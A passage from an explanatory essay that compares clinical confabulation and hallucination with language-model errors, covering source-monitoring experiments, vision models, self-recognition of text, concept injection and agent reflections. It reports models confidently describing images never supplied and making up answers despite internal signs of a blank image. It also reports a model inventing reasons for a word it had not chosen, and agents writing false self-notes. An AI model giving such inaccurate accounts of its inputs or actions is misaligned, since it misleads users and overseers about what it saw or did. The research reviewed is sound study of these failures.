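Five of the six patients who acted on their confabulations took both runs, and all five scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy participant. The other amnesic patients scored about the same as the healthy participants. Yet the two groups of patients had done equally well in the first run, so the confabulating patients did not simply have weaker memories. Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed*, a commentary on a 1999 follow-up study, suggests that such patients may activate too many memories rather than too few.

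Nahum, Schnider and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten patients who acted on their confabulations. These patients scored 0.52 on average, against 0.18 for the other amnesic patients. A second task tested whether patients learn when their expectations prove wrong. They had to predict which of two faces would appear with a black disk on its nose. The disk occasionally moved to the other face, and patients were supposed to switch their prediction. Those who acted on their confabulations stuck with the old face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the others.

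This matches their behaviour on the ward. Schnider describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after an artery burst, who believed she worked there. She kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients, and never finding any did not change her mind. When patients like her recover, their false alarms on the picture test decline along with their confabulations.

The theory explains fewer cases than its name suggests. Only a fairly small share of patients who produce momentary confabulations fail the picture test, and the test may predict much less when researchers select patients by the cause of their brain damage rather than by the severity of their amnesia. The proposed timing is also disputed. Schnider concluded from recordings of healthy people's brain activity that filtering happens 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory is activated, before the person has recognised its content. Dalla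 Barba and La Corte find it hard to see how the brain could verify a memory of last night's dinner so fast. Their objection is weaker if the brain only has to sense whether a thought concerns the present.

### Habits and wishes

Dalla Barba's explanation starts from the observation that most confabulations are ordinary. One patient waiting for a brain scan told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that the patient had problems too and had sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. In one study that Dalla Barba and La Corte cite, fewer than 5% of confabulations were bizarre. In most, patients mistook a habit for a particular event. For example, a man who used to go to work every day says that he went to work yesterday.

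Plausible confabulations are hard to spot, and they may sometimes be true. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that confabulations can be accurate. For example, a patient who says he drank coffee this morning because he usually does might be right, even if he has no memory of drinking it.

Dalla Barba and La Corte think that these patients have a disturbance in temporal consciousness, their term for the awareness of personal time. This awareness normally lets people pick out unique events in their past, present and future, but confabulating patients pick out routines instead. In one experiment, people saw some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients, but not other amnesic patients, mistook repeated items for ones they had seen only once. The theory also explains why patients confabulate about the future as well as the past.

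The habit explanation fits the imaginary friend less well, since there is no sign that the patient usually took friends to hospital. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits, the patient may infer the best available explanation of the situation. That is reasonable, but it reintroduces a version of gap-filling. They also hold that patients confabulate only if at least part of the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming memories of events, still works. Schnider disagrees, saying that even extensive damage to the hippocampus does not prevent confabulation.

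None of this explains why patients confabulate one thing and not another. Aikaterini Fotopoulou, whose 2005 thesis is titled *Confabulation: Constructing motivated memories*, argues that wishes shape the content. Confabulations often have a pleasant tone and improve on the patient's circumstances, for example by making the patient a working psychiatrist. But some are dreadful. Nahum and colleagues studied a patient who believed that his wife and daughter had just died and that he had to arrange their funeral, although both regularly visited him. Wishes may influence which false memory comes to mind, but they don't explain why the patient can't reject it.

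### How much source misattribution explains

Source misattribution describes the content of many confabulations well. Patients recall something real, such as words from an earlier test, a habit from working life or a child who needed feeding decades ago, but place it in the wrong context. Calling this a source error mostly describes it. It is harder to explain why these patients make such errors so persistently when others with equally poor source memory do not.

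Schnider's picture test offers a partial answer. A patient who thinks she saw a drawing in this run when she saw it only in the last one has misjudged where her memory came from, so the test measures source monitoring in the broad sense. Schnider insists that it does not measure source monitoring, because ordinary source tests require conscious effort and engage a different part of the frontal lobe. His objection holds for slow source judgements, but the test may measure the kind that matters most here, a fast judgement about whether a memory belongs to the present.

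So source misattribution, in this broad sense, is probably central to the confabulations that patients act on. It explains less about momentary confabulations, which Nahum and colleagues also linked to gap-filling and difficulty switching between tasks. It doesn't explain Henry's claim that his children were adopted, which looks more like an inference from a false premise than a misplaced memory.

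### Predictions for language models

Most patients confabulate about their own lives, while language models mostly fabricate facts about the world. A comparison therefore has to rest on the pattern of errors and not on their subject. If model fabrications work like clinical confabulations, four things should follow:

- Models should fill gaps selectively. They should often admit that they have never heard of Princess Lolita, but supply false details about a real, obscure researcher whose name brings related material into play. A model that invented answers to both equally often would be unlike most of these patients.
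- False answers should consist largely of real material in the wrong place, such as one author's paper under another author's name. The invented Schleider reference fits, though that alone doesn't show any confusion about sources.
- Models should be about as confident in their fabrications as in their correct answers. Triviño and colleagues describe a strong feeling of rightness in confabulating patients. Because training can make a model sound confident whatever the state of its knowledge, researchers need to look at its activations and its actions as well as its words.
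- Fabrications should survive contradiction. A model should defend a false claim against good evidence, and may invent a second one to protect the first, as Henry did. The resistance need not be absolute, since systematic feedback reduced confabulation in the patients whom Triviño and colleagues treated. But a model that drops any claim, true or false, as soon as a user objects would behave very differently from the woman with the suitcase.

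## Does source monitoring separate confabulation from hallucination?

In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue that hallucination is the wrong comparison for AI fabrications, because a hallucination is a sensory experience and language models have no sensory experiences to mistake for reality. A confabulation is a mistaken reconstruction shaped by knowledge, expectations and context, which they think fairly describes what a language model does when it writes plausible text from patterns in its training data. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, also prefers "confabulation".

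The argument against "hallucination" is convincing for a text-only model, but the argument for "confabulation" is weaker. Smith and colleagues say the word has the advantage of not implying consciousness, yet its definition relies on memory and intent, which are also psychological terms. They also liken language models to a left brain hemisphere working without the right one, although most confabulating patients have damage towards the front of the brain. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, accept "confabulation" as a general term but think some errors need other names, such as suggestibility when a model picks up a falsehood from the user's question.

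### Inner speech heard as a voice

Source errors may not separate confabulation from hallucination, because a leading theory attributes hallucinated voices to them too. Most people talk silently to themselves, and according to this theory, someone who hears a voice say "they're watching you" has mistaken their own inner speech for someone else's. The psychologist Chris Frith first suggested that such patients have trouble monitoring their own actions and thoughts, according to *External misattribution of internal thoughts and proneness to auditory hallucinations*.

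Two kinds of experiment support the idea. In one, researchers distort people's voices and play them back as they speak. People who hallucinate are more likely than healthy people to think the voice belongs to someone else. In the other, a participant and an experimenter each say some words, and the participant later has to remember who said which. People who hallucinate are also more likely to credit their own words to the experimenter.

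Schizophrenia can affect memory in other ways, so a better test compares patients who hear voices with patients who don't. *Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience and Source Monitoring in Schizophrenia* reports that in brain-imaging studies that made this comparison, patients who currently heard voices wrongly attributed more items to an outside source. NeuRA's *Metacognition* (2022), an evidence summary from an Australian research institute, reports that patients with voices had a medium-sized deficit in recognising what came from themselves, but none in recognising new items. Generally poor memory is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. Visual hallucinations may involve a similar error, since *Source memory errors in schizophrenia, hallucinations and negative symptoms* (2012) links them to a tendency to remember words as pictures.

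The evidence is less solid than it looks. A 2013 meta-analysis by Brookwell, Bentall and Varese found medium-to-large associations between hallucinations and performance on these tasks, but individual studies disagree. *Measurement practices in hallucinations research* notes that the median clinical study in that meta-analysis had only 30 participants. A sample that small gives a reasonably precise estimate only if the true correlation is about 0.70, which would be very strong.

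### Expecting to hear a voice

Many studies use a task that doesn't involve memory. Participants listen to noise that sometimes contains a faint voice and say whether they heard one. Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus (2026), in *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies*, pooled 15 such studies with 1,391 participants. People who hallucinated, or were prone to it, said "voice" on weaker evidence. The difference in response bias was 0.56 standard deviations overall (*g* = −0.56, where negative values mean a lower threshold). In the five studies of patients it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.58. But those five studies had only 210 patients in total, and their results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find no difference or the opposite. Leaving out outliers and small studies reduced the overall figure to 0.39.

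Brookwell and colleagues took this bias as a sign that people mistake their own thoughts for outside events. But the task doesn't show that participants had such thoughts. Someone who just expected a voice would give the same answers. Medcalf-Bell and colleagues think the task broadly measures how much people rely on expectations when a sound is unclear.

This points to a rival account of hallucination. On this account, perception always combines what the senses deliver with what the brain expects, and gives more weight to whichever seems more reliable. In a simple version:

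Perception = (*w*₁ × expectation + *w*₂ × sensory evidence) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

Suppose a woman expects a voice with a loudness of 10, but her ears deliver only noise, which counts as 0. If her senses get four times the weight of her expectation, the weighted average is 2, which she may ignore. If the weights are reversed, it is 8, and she hears a voice. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) mention that the odds of auditory hallucinations rise by about 2% for every decibel of hearing loss in the better ear. This fits the account, because poor hearing would leave expectations with more influence.

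Hearing areas of the brain may also produce false perceptions by themselves. *Cortical Activations During Auditory Verbal Hallucinations in Schizophrenia* notes that people without schizophrenia can hear sounds or words when surgeons electrically stimulate the temporal cortex. Most of these mechanisms are compatible with one another.

Whichever is right, a person who hallucinates mistakes something from her own brain for something outside it. A patient who confabulates a trip to the office yesterday has also mistaken the origin of a thought. Source misattribution is therefore part of both conditions, so we could not decide which word to use by finding it in a language model.

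### What does separate them

The clearest difference is that only a person who hallucinates seems to hear or see something. Hallucinations also seem to be happening now, while most confabulations are about the past. This second difference is less reliable, because patients also confabulate about where they are and what they are about to do.

The content tends to differ too. Hallucinated voices often insult or threaten people and repeat themselves, according to de Boer and colleagues, while confabulations mostly describe ordinary events and don't typically repeat.

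Hallucination, unlike confabulation, can also continue after the patient recognises the error. Someone can go on hearing a voice while knowing that nobody is there, and cognitive behavioural therapy encourages patients to question their voices in this way. But a patient who realises that she did not go to the office has stopped confabulating, even if she still seems to remember going.

Applied to three kinds of model error, these features give different results:

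| | False fact answered from the weights | Misread word in the context | Description of an image that nobody supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual character | None | Error about real input | Sounds like a report of something seen, but may rest on words alone |
| Past or present | Material from past training | Present input | Supposedly present input |
| Kind of content | Plausible, often with real parts | Often a likelier word than the real one | Plausible, but skewed towards disease in medical cases |
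| Insight | Varies | The model could check the text | Varies greatly between models |
| Closest clinical term | Confabulation | Illusion | Confabulation, as in Anton's syndrome |

The invented Schleider reference belongs in the first column if the model had no documents to read. A misread word is different because the right answer is in front of the model, so there is no gap in its knowledge to fill. Berberette and colleagues give the example of a translation in which a boy who jumps over a creek becomes a girl. Psychiatrists call a distorted perception of something real an illusion, and that is the closer term here. (Models also misread words in tests of source memory, as the next section describes.)

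De Boer and colleagues treat the model's error on the question about Moses and the ark as confabulation, but "illusion" seems to fit better, because the model has the relevant knowledge and misreads a name.

Models can also misread pictures. *VOPE* (2025) measured how much the model LLaVA-1.5 attends to an image as it writes. When the model wrongly named an object in a factual description, it was attending to the wrong part of the picture. When researchers asked it to imagine an object, it attended little to the picture and relied mainly on the text it had already written. The factual errors therefore look more like misperceptions than free invention.

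### Images that nobody supplied

Some models describe pictures they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about images to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching any images. One question was what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions common in AI testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

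Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage, meaning that the model invents the input itself. They use "hallucination" for an invented detail within a valid task, such as a made-up citation in an essay. The labels are almost the wrong way round by clinical standards, because a confident report of an absent picture sounds much more like a hallucination than a made-up citation does.

The models also describe atypical pictures. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma.

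Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation. Standard training pairs every question with the right image, so models never learn what to do without one. They may then answer as if they had filled in the likeliest image:

*p*(answer | question, no image) ≈ *p*(answer | question, likeliest image)

People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, so the most likely image often shows a disease. This resembles the expectation account of hallucination, but with no sensory evidence. Ahmed and colleagues also trained models to decline when an image was blank or wrong, which cut the share of mirages from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, one model also declined to answer 3.5–25% of questions with valid images, depending on the training run. The drop in mirages suggests that the gap in training matters, but it doesn't show that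 models fill in anything like an image.

A model could also answer from the wording of the question alone. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model was given a completely black picture and asked whether it matched a text about basketball players. The model reported two people in basketball jerseys. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) found that models often treat things mentioned in the text as if they were in the image, even though some of the models' artificial neurons consistently signal when those things are absent.

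Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suspect that models sometimes build a false image in their activations and sometimes rely on words. Their probes could detect mirage-like answers, most easily for radiology questions whose wording offered few clues. But the probes detected nothing in the components that first process an image, and the team has not tested whether false images cause any of the answers. It is therefore still unclear whether mirages are perceptual.

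### Blind patients who describe what they see

People with Anton's syndrome are blind because of brain damage, usually to the visual areas at the back of the brain, but they deny that they are blind and describe what they claim to see. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old patient who walked into objects, denied that she had lost her sight and gave false accounts of her surroundings.

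A 67-year-old man known as A.M. became blind after a stroke during heart surgery. In *Facial blindsight*, Solcà, Guggisberg and colleagues (2015) report that he couldn't detect a hand waving in front of his face. When he heard someone, he described the person as wearing red clothes and a green hat. The model that reported basketball jerseys did something similar. In both cases another source, a sound for A.M. and a sentence for the model, supplied the subject of the scene, and the rest was invented.

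Clinicians call such descriptions confabulations, although they are about the present and sound like perception. We can't tell from A.M.'s words whether he had a mental image of a green hat or only believed that he could see one, and it is even harder to tell with a model.

The comparison is less close on insight. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine models 1,000 questions each, replacing every image with a black one. In every model, a probe of the activations detected whether the image was black with at least 99% accuracy. In 48% of cases, the model registered the black image and refused to answer or said the image was blank. But in 28%, it made up an answer, even though the black image had changed its predictions and made statements such as "The image is completely black" much more probable. Two Qwen3-VL models refused 93% and 98% of the time, while Pixtral-12B made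 up an answer despite these internal signs in 72% of cases.

The models may not have used this information, and something similar might be true of Anton's syndrome. Nobody knows why patients deny their blindness, but *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours the theory that damaged connections between brain areas are often responsible. A.M. had visual information that he could not report. He could tell photographs of his own therapists from those of other therapists 93% of the time, yet he said a photograph of his wife showed his best friend, a man.

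The false assumption seems easier to correct in models. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it answered more cautiously and got fewer questions right than when it behaved as if it could see. But models tend to underestimate how much missing material affects their answers. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), ten models predicted how often their answers would change if a missing image or text were restored, and the true figure was higher in 78 of 80 comparisons. The models rarely reported needing the missing material, but those reports were usually correct.

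### Where "hallucination" may be the better word

Speech recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke, particularly when there is silence or unclear speech. De Boer and colleagues think "hallucination" suits these errors better than it suits a chatbot's false facts. The program works from sound, and a weak signal makes errors more likely, as it does in people. The content also resembles that of human hallucinations, since the invented text is often repetitive and 38% of it contains harmful material such as violence or offensive stereotypes. But the harmful content comes from patterns in the training data, not from anything like a patient's distress.

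The word may also suit a vision model that reports an expected feature missing from a real image. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) tested nine models on questions about 183 cases with a visible lesion. When a plain grey image replaced the original, none of the models reported the lesion, and all of them responded with a request for a better image. But when researchers erased only the lesion, the models still reported it in 42% to 57% of cases. So a model can respond correctly to a missing image and still report something absent from a real one. Expectation is a natural explanation, but the editing may also have left traces that the models detected.

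Researchers deliberately produced the closest match to a clinical hallucination. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) steered the model Gemma-3-27B towards a concept, such as "dog", and asked it what it saw and whether anyone had injected a thought. The method loosely resembles stimulating a patient's temporal cortex.

When the researchers added the concept while the model wrote its answer, with only a grey image to look at, the model correctly identified it as an injected thought in 35% of trials. It claimed to see the object in 23% of trials, and in 51% when the injection was stronger. The source monitoring framework similarly predicts that people are more likely to mistake an imagined object for one they saw if they imagined it vividly. When the question didn't explain that injected thoughts are separate from the image, the share of false sightings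 rose from 23% to 65%.

When the researchers instead added the concept where the model processes the image, the model claimed to see the object in almost half the trials and almost never reported an injected thought. The same method made the model mention absent objects in 87% of its captions for real photographs. These errors are source misattributions, but they are also false reports that an object is present, so "hallucination" describes them better than "confabulation". No one yet knows whether models make the same mistake when nobody has altered their activations.

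## Can a model tell its own words and actions from what it was given?

Models also make source errors when nobody has altered their activations. Ranjan and colleagues tested six models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3 in two sizes (12 billion and 27 billion weights), a lower-memory version of each, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The task resembled the experiment in which people perceived or imagined the second word of pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy".

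The model received either two related words, the second of which it had to copy, or one word and a blank to fill with a word of its own. It then rated how closely the words were related, labeled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

### Tests with the answer in view

In the first experiment, each model judged a word's source soon after the word appeared, either in the same reply or a couple of messages later. Every model identified its own words correctly every time.

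The perfect scores are less impressive than they sound because the model only had to check the message with the word pair, which was still in the context and showed either a second word or a row of underscores. Even a person with a very bad memory could do the same if the question card were still on the table. Ranjan and colleagues also attribute the scores to this kind of lookup.

The mistakes on supplied words are therefore more surprising. Llama 3.3 labelled 94% of these words correctly when it did everything in one reply and 100% when the questions came in separate messages. But the smaller Gemma 3 got only 48% right with separate messages, no better than guessing.

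One reason is that models sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying the one supplied, an error Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination. The smaller Gemma 3 misread 63% of supplied words when it did every step in one reply, and 10% when the steps were separate. Misreading was the strongest predictor of a wrong source judgement.

These judgements may not have been wrong, though. Suppose the pair is "bed" and "pillow", and the model writes "sleep" instead of "pillow". If it then answers "internal", the experiment counts a source error because the second word was supplied. But "sleep" did come from the model, so it gave the right source for the word it had written, even though it had copied the pair incorrectly.

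Misreading can't explain all the errors. In the one-reply format, the smaller Gemma 3 gave the right source for all 53 words it copied correctly. With separate messages, it copied 129 words correctly but gave the right source for only 53.5% of them. It was also usually more confident when it was right in the one-reply format, but with separate messages it was more often confident when it was wrong.

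The models misread slightly fewer words when the words in a pair were closely related. Related words cause false memories in people, but they seem to help a model copy, since it might have written a related word anyway.

### Tests after a delay

In the second experiment, the model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs, half of them supplied in full and half with a blank to fill in. After the last pair, Ranjan and colleagues gave it the first word of each pair and asked where the second had come from. They ran 4,800 of these conversations, which produced 72,000 source judgements. In half of the conversations, each new message began with feedback on the model's previous answer.

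| | Own words correctly labelled | Supplied words correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at once | 100% | From about half to 100%, depending on the model and format |
| Tested after a delay, no feedback | 38% | 76% |
| Tested after a delay, with feedback | 57% | 57% |

The "delay" was additional text rather than elapsed time. The original pairs stayed in the conversation, so a model could in principle still look up the answer. A model that failed to do so would be like a person who had a full transcript of the study phase and didn't use it.

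Without feedback, the models mislabeled their own words as supplied much more often than the reverse. Ranjan and colleagues see this as support for the source monitoring framework, which predicts that supplied words leave richer perceptual traces and so are easier to identify. The signal detection measures suggest instead that the models could barely tell the sources apart and tended to answer "supplied" regardless of the source. On average, they called 38% of their own words and 24% of the supplied words "internal". Using the formulas given earlier, that works out to a d′ of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.5.

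Even 0.4 overstates how well most of the models did. Llama 3.3 had a d′ of 2.0 in the shorter conversations and 1.6 in the longer ones, but most of the others were close to 0. The memory-saving version of the larger Gemma 3 labelled all its own words as supplied in 376 of 400 conversations. A model that answers "supplied" to nearly everything will label most supplied words correctly, whether or not they left any trace.

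The models made mistakes even on words they had read correctly. Without feedback, they correctly labelled 79% of the supplied words they had copied accurately, compared with 68% of those they had misread. Their average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence varied far more from model to model than between right and wrong answers.

### What feedback changed

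The feedback told a model whether its last answer was right and named the correct source. Accuracy on the models' own words rose by 18 percentage points, but accuracy on supplied words fell by 20, and the average across both kinds stayed at 57%. Feedback seems to have removed the bias towards "supplied" without making the models better at telling the sources apart. It also made them misread more words.

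The models reacted very differently. In the shorter conversations, Llama 3.3 improved to a d′ of 2.3, but its Type 2 AUC was only 0.34, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Ranjan and colleagues take this as a warning against trusting a model's stated confidence. But they also note that the low figure comes from a difference in confidence between the two kinds of words, which is the problem described earlier with tests that mix two sources. Within the supplied words, Llama 3.3's confidence became a better guide to whether it was right when it received feedback.

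The smaller Gemma 3 got its answers backwards, which Ranjan and colleagues call a response inversion. Its d′ fell to −0.95 in the shorter conversations with feedback. An unbiased model with that score would get about 32% of each kind of word right, compared with 50% for guessing. A score this far below chance suggests that the model had some information about the source but attached the wrong labels to it.

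But a model could also score this badly with no information about the source. Each of these tests had five words of each kind, and the feedback kept revealing the right answers, so the more often "internal" had been right, the fewer "internal" words were left. A model that always chose the label that had been right most often up to that point would get only about 35% right. This strategy can't fully explain Gemma's score, because it gets worse towards the end of a test, while Gemma's accuracy partly recovered. Still, this possibility makes the negative score weak evidence of a hidden source memory.

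### Could the software have cut off the study phase?

Ranjan and colleagues ran the models with Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, and used the default context length. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, Ollama drops the oldest messages when a conversation gets too long, without warning unless the user has turned on detailed logging. If the default was too short, the models may have failed because the study phase had been dropped.

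Ollama's *Context length* gives the current default as about 4,000 tokens on graphics cards with less than 24 GiB of memory, 32,000 on cards with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 on cards with more. The default was 2,048 tokens until version 0.6.7 doubled it, according to a note by the developer tidely in *ollama*.

A rough count from the published prompts suggests that the conversations without feedback were about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens long. They would have fitted into 4,096 tokens, but the longer ones would not have fitted into 2,048. The cut-off probably doesn't explain the main result in any case, because Llama 4 did about as badly as the small models. It is the largest of the six models and needs the most memory, so it should have had at least as long a context as Llama 3.3.

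The results from the longer conversations with feedback are more doubtful, since those conversations probably ran to 7,000 tokens or more. With feedback, Llama 4 improved steadily over the shorter tests but declined sharply over the longer ones, as we would expect if the early pairs had dropped out of the context. Other explanations are possible, but these results shouldn't be relied on much until someone repeats the tests with a longer context.

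All six models date from late 2024 or early 2025 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The instructions were terse and awkward, and a small model may have misunderstood them. The safest conclusion is that some models lose track of who supplied a word even when the record is in their context, though Llama 3.3's scores show that not every model does.

### Recognising text by its predictability

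The word-pair test asks for an explicit judgement, but models also react to their own text without being asked. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this reaction using entropy, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible token, and the sum runs over all of them. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, *H* is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, *H* is 0.06.

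Five models answered the same 20 questions, and each then read all the answers without labels showing who wrote them. Every model was more certain about what came next (its predictions had lower entropy) when it read its own answers than when it read any other model's. Asvin G. and Lindsey report that entropy differed overall by a factor of three to four between a model's own text and other text. The gap between a model's own answers and other models' was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion.

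Training as an assistant seems to produce the effect. OLMo 3 comes with copies saved at different stages of its training. The copy saved after pretraining showed no difference between its own text and other models' text. After training on sample conversations, the model recognised its own text only in the assistant's part of a conversation. After training on people's preferences between answers, it also recognised its own text outside that part.

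Part of the mechanism is fairly simple. The surprise of a token, *S*, is −ln *p*, so an unlikely token has a high surprise. When a model picks its own tokens at random according to their probabilities, their surprise is on average equal to its entropy. Text by someone else contains more tokens that the model would not have chosen. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a text and found that the new entropy, *H*′, roughly followed this rule:

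(*H*′ − *H*) / *H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*) / *H* + *β*

The constant *a* is positive, so a token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about the next one. The constant *β* was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative in the assistant's part of a chat. There, the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Steering the model by adding the activation pattern for high surprise raised the entropy, which supports a causal link.

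A model can therefore treat its own text differently without having anything like the thought that it wrote the text, just because the text is easy for the model to predict. This predictability resembles the feeling of familiarity in the false fame experiment, which carries some information about the past but doesn't identify the source of the familiarity.

### Recognising an intention

Models can also judge explicitly whether they meant to say something, and they seem to do this in a different way. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 to think of a food and explain why it found the food interesting. They sometimes started its answer with "Haggis is", a prefill, which is text that someone else places in a model's reply as if the model had written it. They then asked the model whether the start of its answer was a prefill. Across five subjects, including foods, sports and technologies, it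 gave a probability of 56% to 99% that it was.

As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for the open question with those for a request to describe haggis. The visible text stayed the same, but the stored results now matched the haggis answer. The probability of "prefill" fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth. The opposite change made the model disown answers it had written freely.

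The replacement worked even when Asvin G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was finished, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model must compare its answer with the stored results when it gives the verdict. When they split the change into two parts, the part related to surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, while the rest had the full effect. The model's implicit reaction to predictable text and its explicit judgement thus rely on different information.

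In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident.

Lindsey then added the concept of bread to Claude's activations while it read the sentence, before the prefill. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as its own choice. It also made up a reason the word had come to mind. In one case the reason was so strange that the model backed away from it, and in another the model stated its reason confidently.

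Two controls make the result more convincing. Adding an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone can't explain it. Adding the right concept after the prefill, while Claude read the question about its intention, didn't work either, so the concept had to be there before the word. Lindsey also checked that Claude could still copy out the original sentence, which shows that the change had not simply replaced what it read.

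This is the closest match to confabulation in any of these experiments. The model accepts something it didn't do as its own action because of a false trace of the past, and then explains it. This also resembles the "it had to be you" rule in people, who tend to credit a word to someone else when they don't remember thinking of it. Claude likewise disowned "bread" when its earlier activations contained no sign of bread, and claimed the word when they did.

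The comparison has limits. Lindsey created the false trace artificially, and its effect varied a lot between models and was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. The trace worked best when inserted slightly more than halfway through the model's layers, while detecting injected concepts worked best about two-thirds of the way through. A model's ability to tell its own words from those it was given may therefore have little in common with its ability to detect injected concepts.

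### Recognising a style

Other researchers show a model a text in a new conversation and ask whether it wrote the text. The conversation contains no earlier exchange to check and no trace of an intention to write the text, so the model has to rely on style, like a person who finds an unsigned page and wonders whether she wrote it.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found that models are bad at recognizing their own writing. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500, then judged whether they had written each text in the whole collection. On average, they were right 82% of the time for the shorter texts and 72% for the longer ones. A model that always denied authorship would be right 90% of the time. When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10% to 11% of the time, hardly better than chance.

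For the longer texts, 97.7% of the models' guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of them. The models' explanations often associated those names with high quality. GPT-5 almost never claimed to be the author, and in one explanation it gave the reason that it shouldn't claim authorship unless it was certain. A model can therefore score low because it is cautious or because it associates certain companies with good models, not only because it can't recognise a style.

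In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) explain why other studies had reported better results. Across 21 models, they found that performance depended on how the test was set up. Models did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone, and better when the texts appeared in the user's message than when they appeared as the assistant's own earlier replies. Performance also varied with the subject of the texts.

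Much of this apparent recognition is a preference for good writing. In the two-text version, the models that most often picked out their own texts were largely the ones that rated their own texts as better. They did very well against weaker writers but worse than chance against stronger ones, whose texts they identified as their own. But the models also use cues other than quality. St. Amand and colleagues used ratings based on people's preferences to estimate how well each model would do against an equally strong writer. With two texts in the user's message, they still expected 21 of 23 model setups to beat chance, 17 of them by a clear margin.

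Models can also learn to recognise their own text. After extra training on this in one format, three smaller models generally improved in others. They also came to prefer their own text more often, which is a problem when developers use a model to grade answers that include its own.

A model's activations contain more information about authorship than its answers show. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models summarise news articles in one or two sentences, then trained simple probes on the models' activations to tell these summaries from human ones. The probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1, where guessing would give 0.5, even when the models read the summaries without the article or the instructions. A measure of how predictable the text was did almost as well with the instructions but failed without them, so predictability is not the only trace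 a model's text leaves.

These probes only had to separate one model's text from human text, which is easier than separating it from another model's. They may have picked up a general AI style. The probe also does the recognising rather than the model, so the result doesn't show that a model could use this information if someone asked.

### False notes that agents write to themselves

A misread word matters little in a laboratory but can matter much more for an agent, a model that carries out a task step by step and often keeps notes on its own work. If the agent writes down a guess, it later reads that guess in the same context as its real instructions.

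*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied records of agents using a method called Reflexion. After each failed attempt, the agent writes down what went wrong and reads these reflections before trying again. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and did household tasks in a text-based game. One agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the game stated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

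On 16 of 50 tasks that the agents failed at least once, their reflections mostly repeated earlier ones almost word for word. None of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the right object. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation and compare it to a failure of reality monitoring.

Dixit and colleagues define confabulation more loosely than clinicians do. They count any reflection that leaves out the right object, so a note such as "I should search more carefully" would be a confabulation even though it says nothing false. The total of zero is also uncertain, because they took the right object from the names of the task files. If some of those files belonged to different records, the notes would look just as wrong. A check against the instructions the agents read would show whether this happened.

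To fix the problem, the researchers used a simple program to search the record for actions that had failed or that the agent kept repeating. The program listed these for the model, which no longer had to work out by itself what had gone wrong. After this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object. But the new instructions also restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects, so this reminder alone may have produced much of the improvement. A later model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without any of this help.

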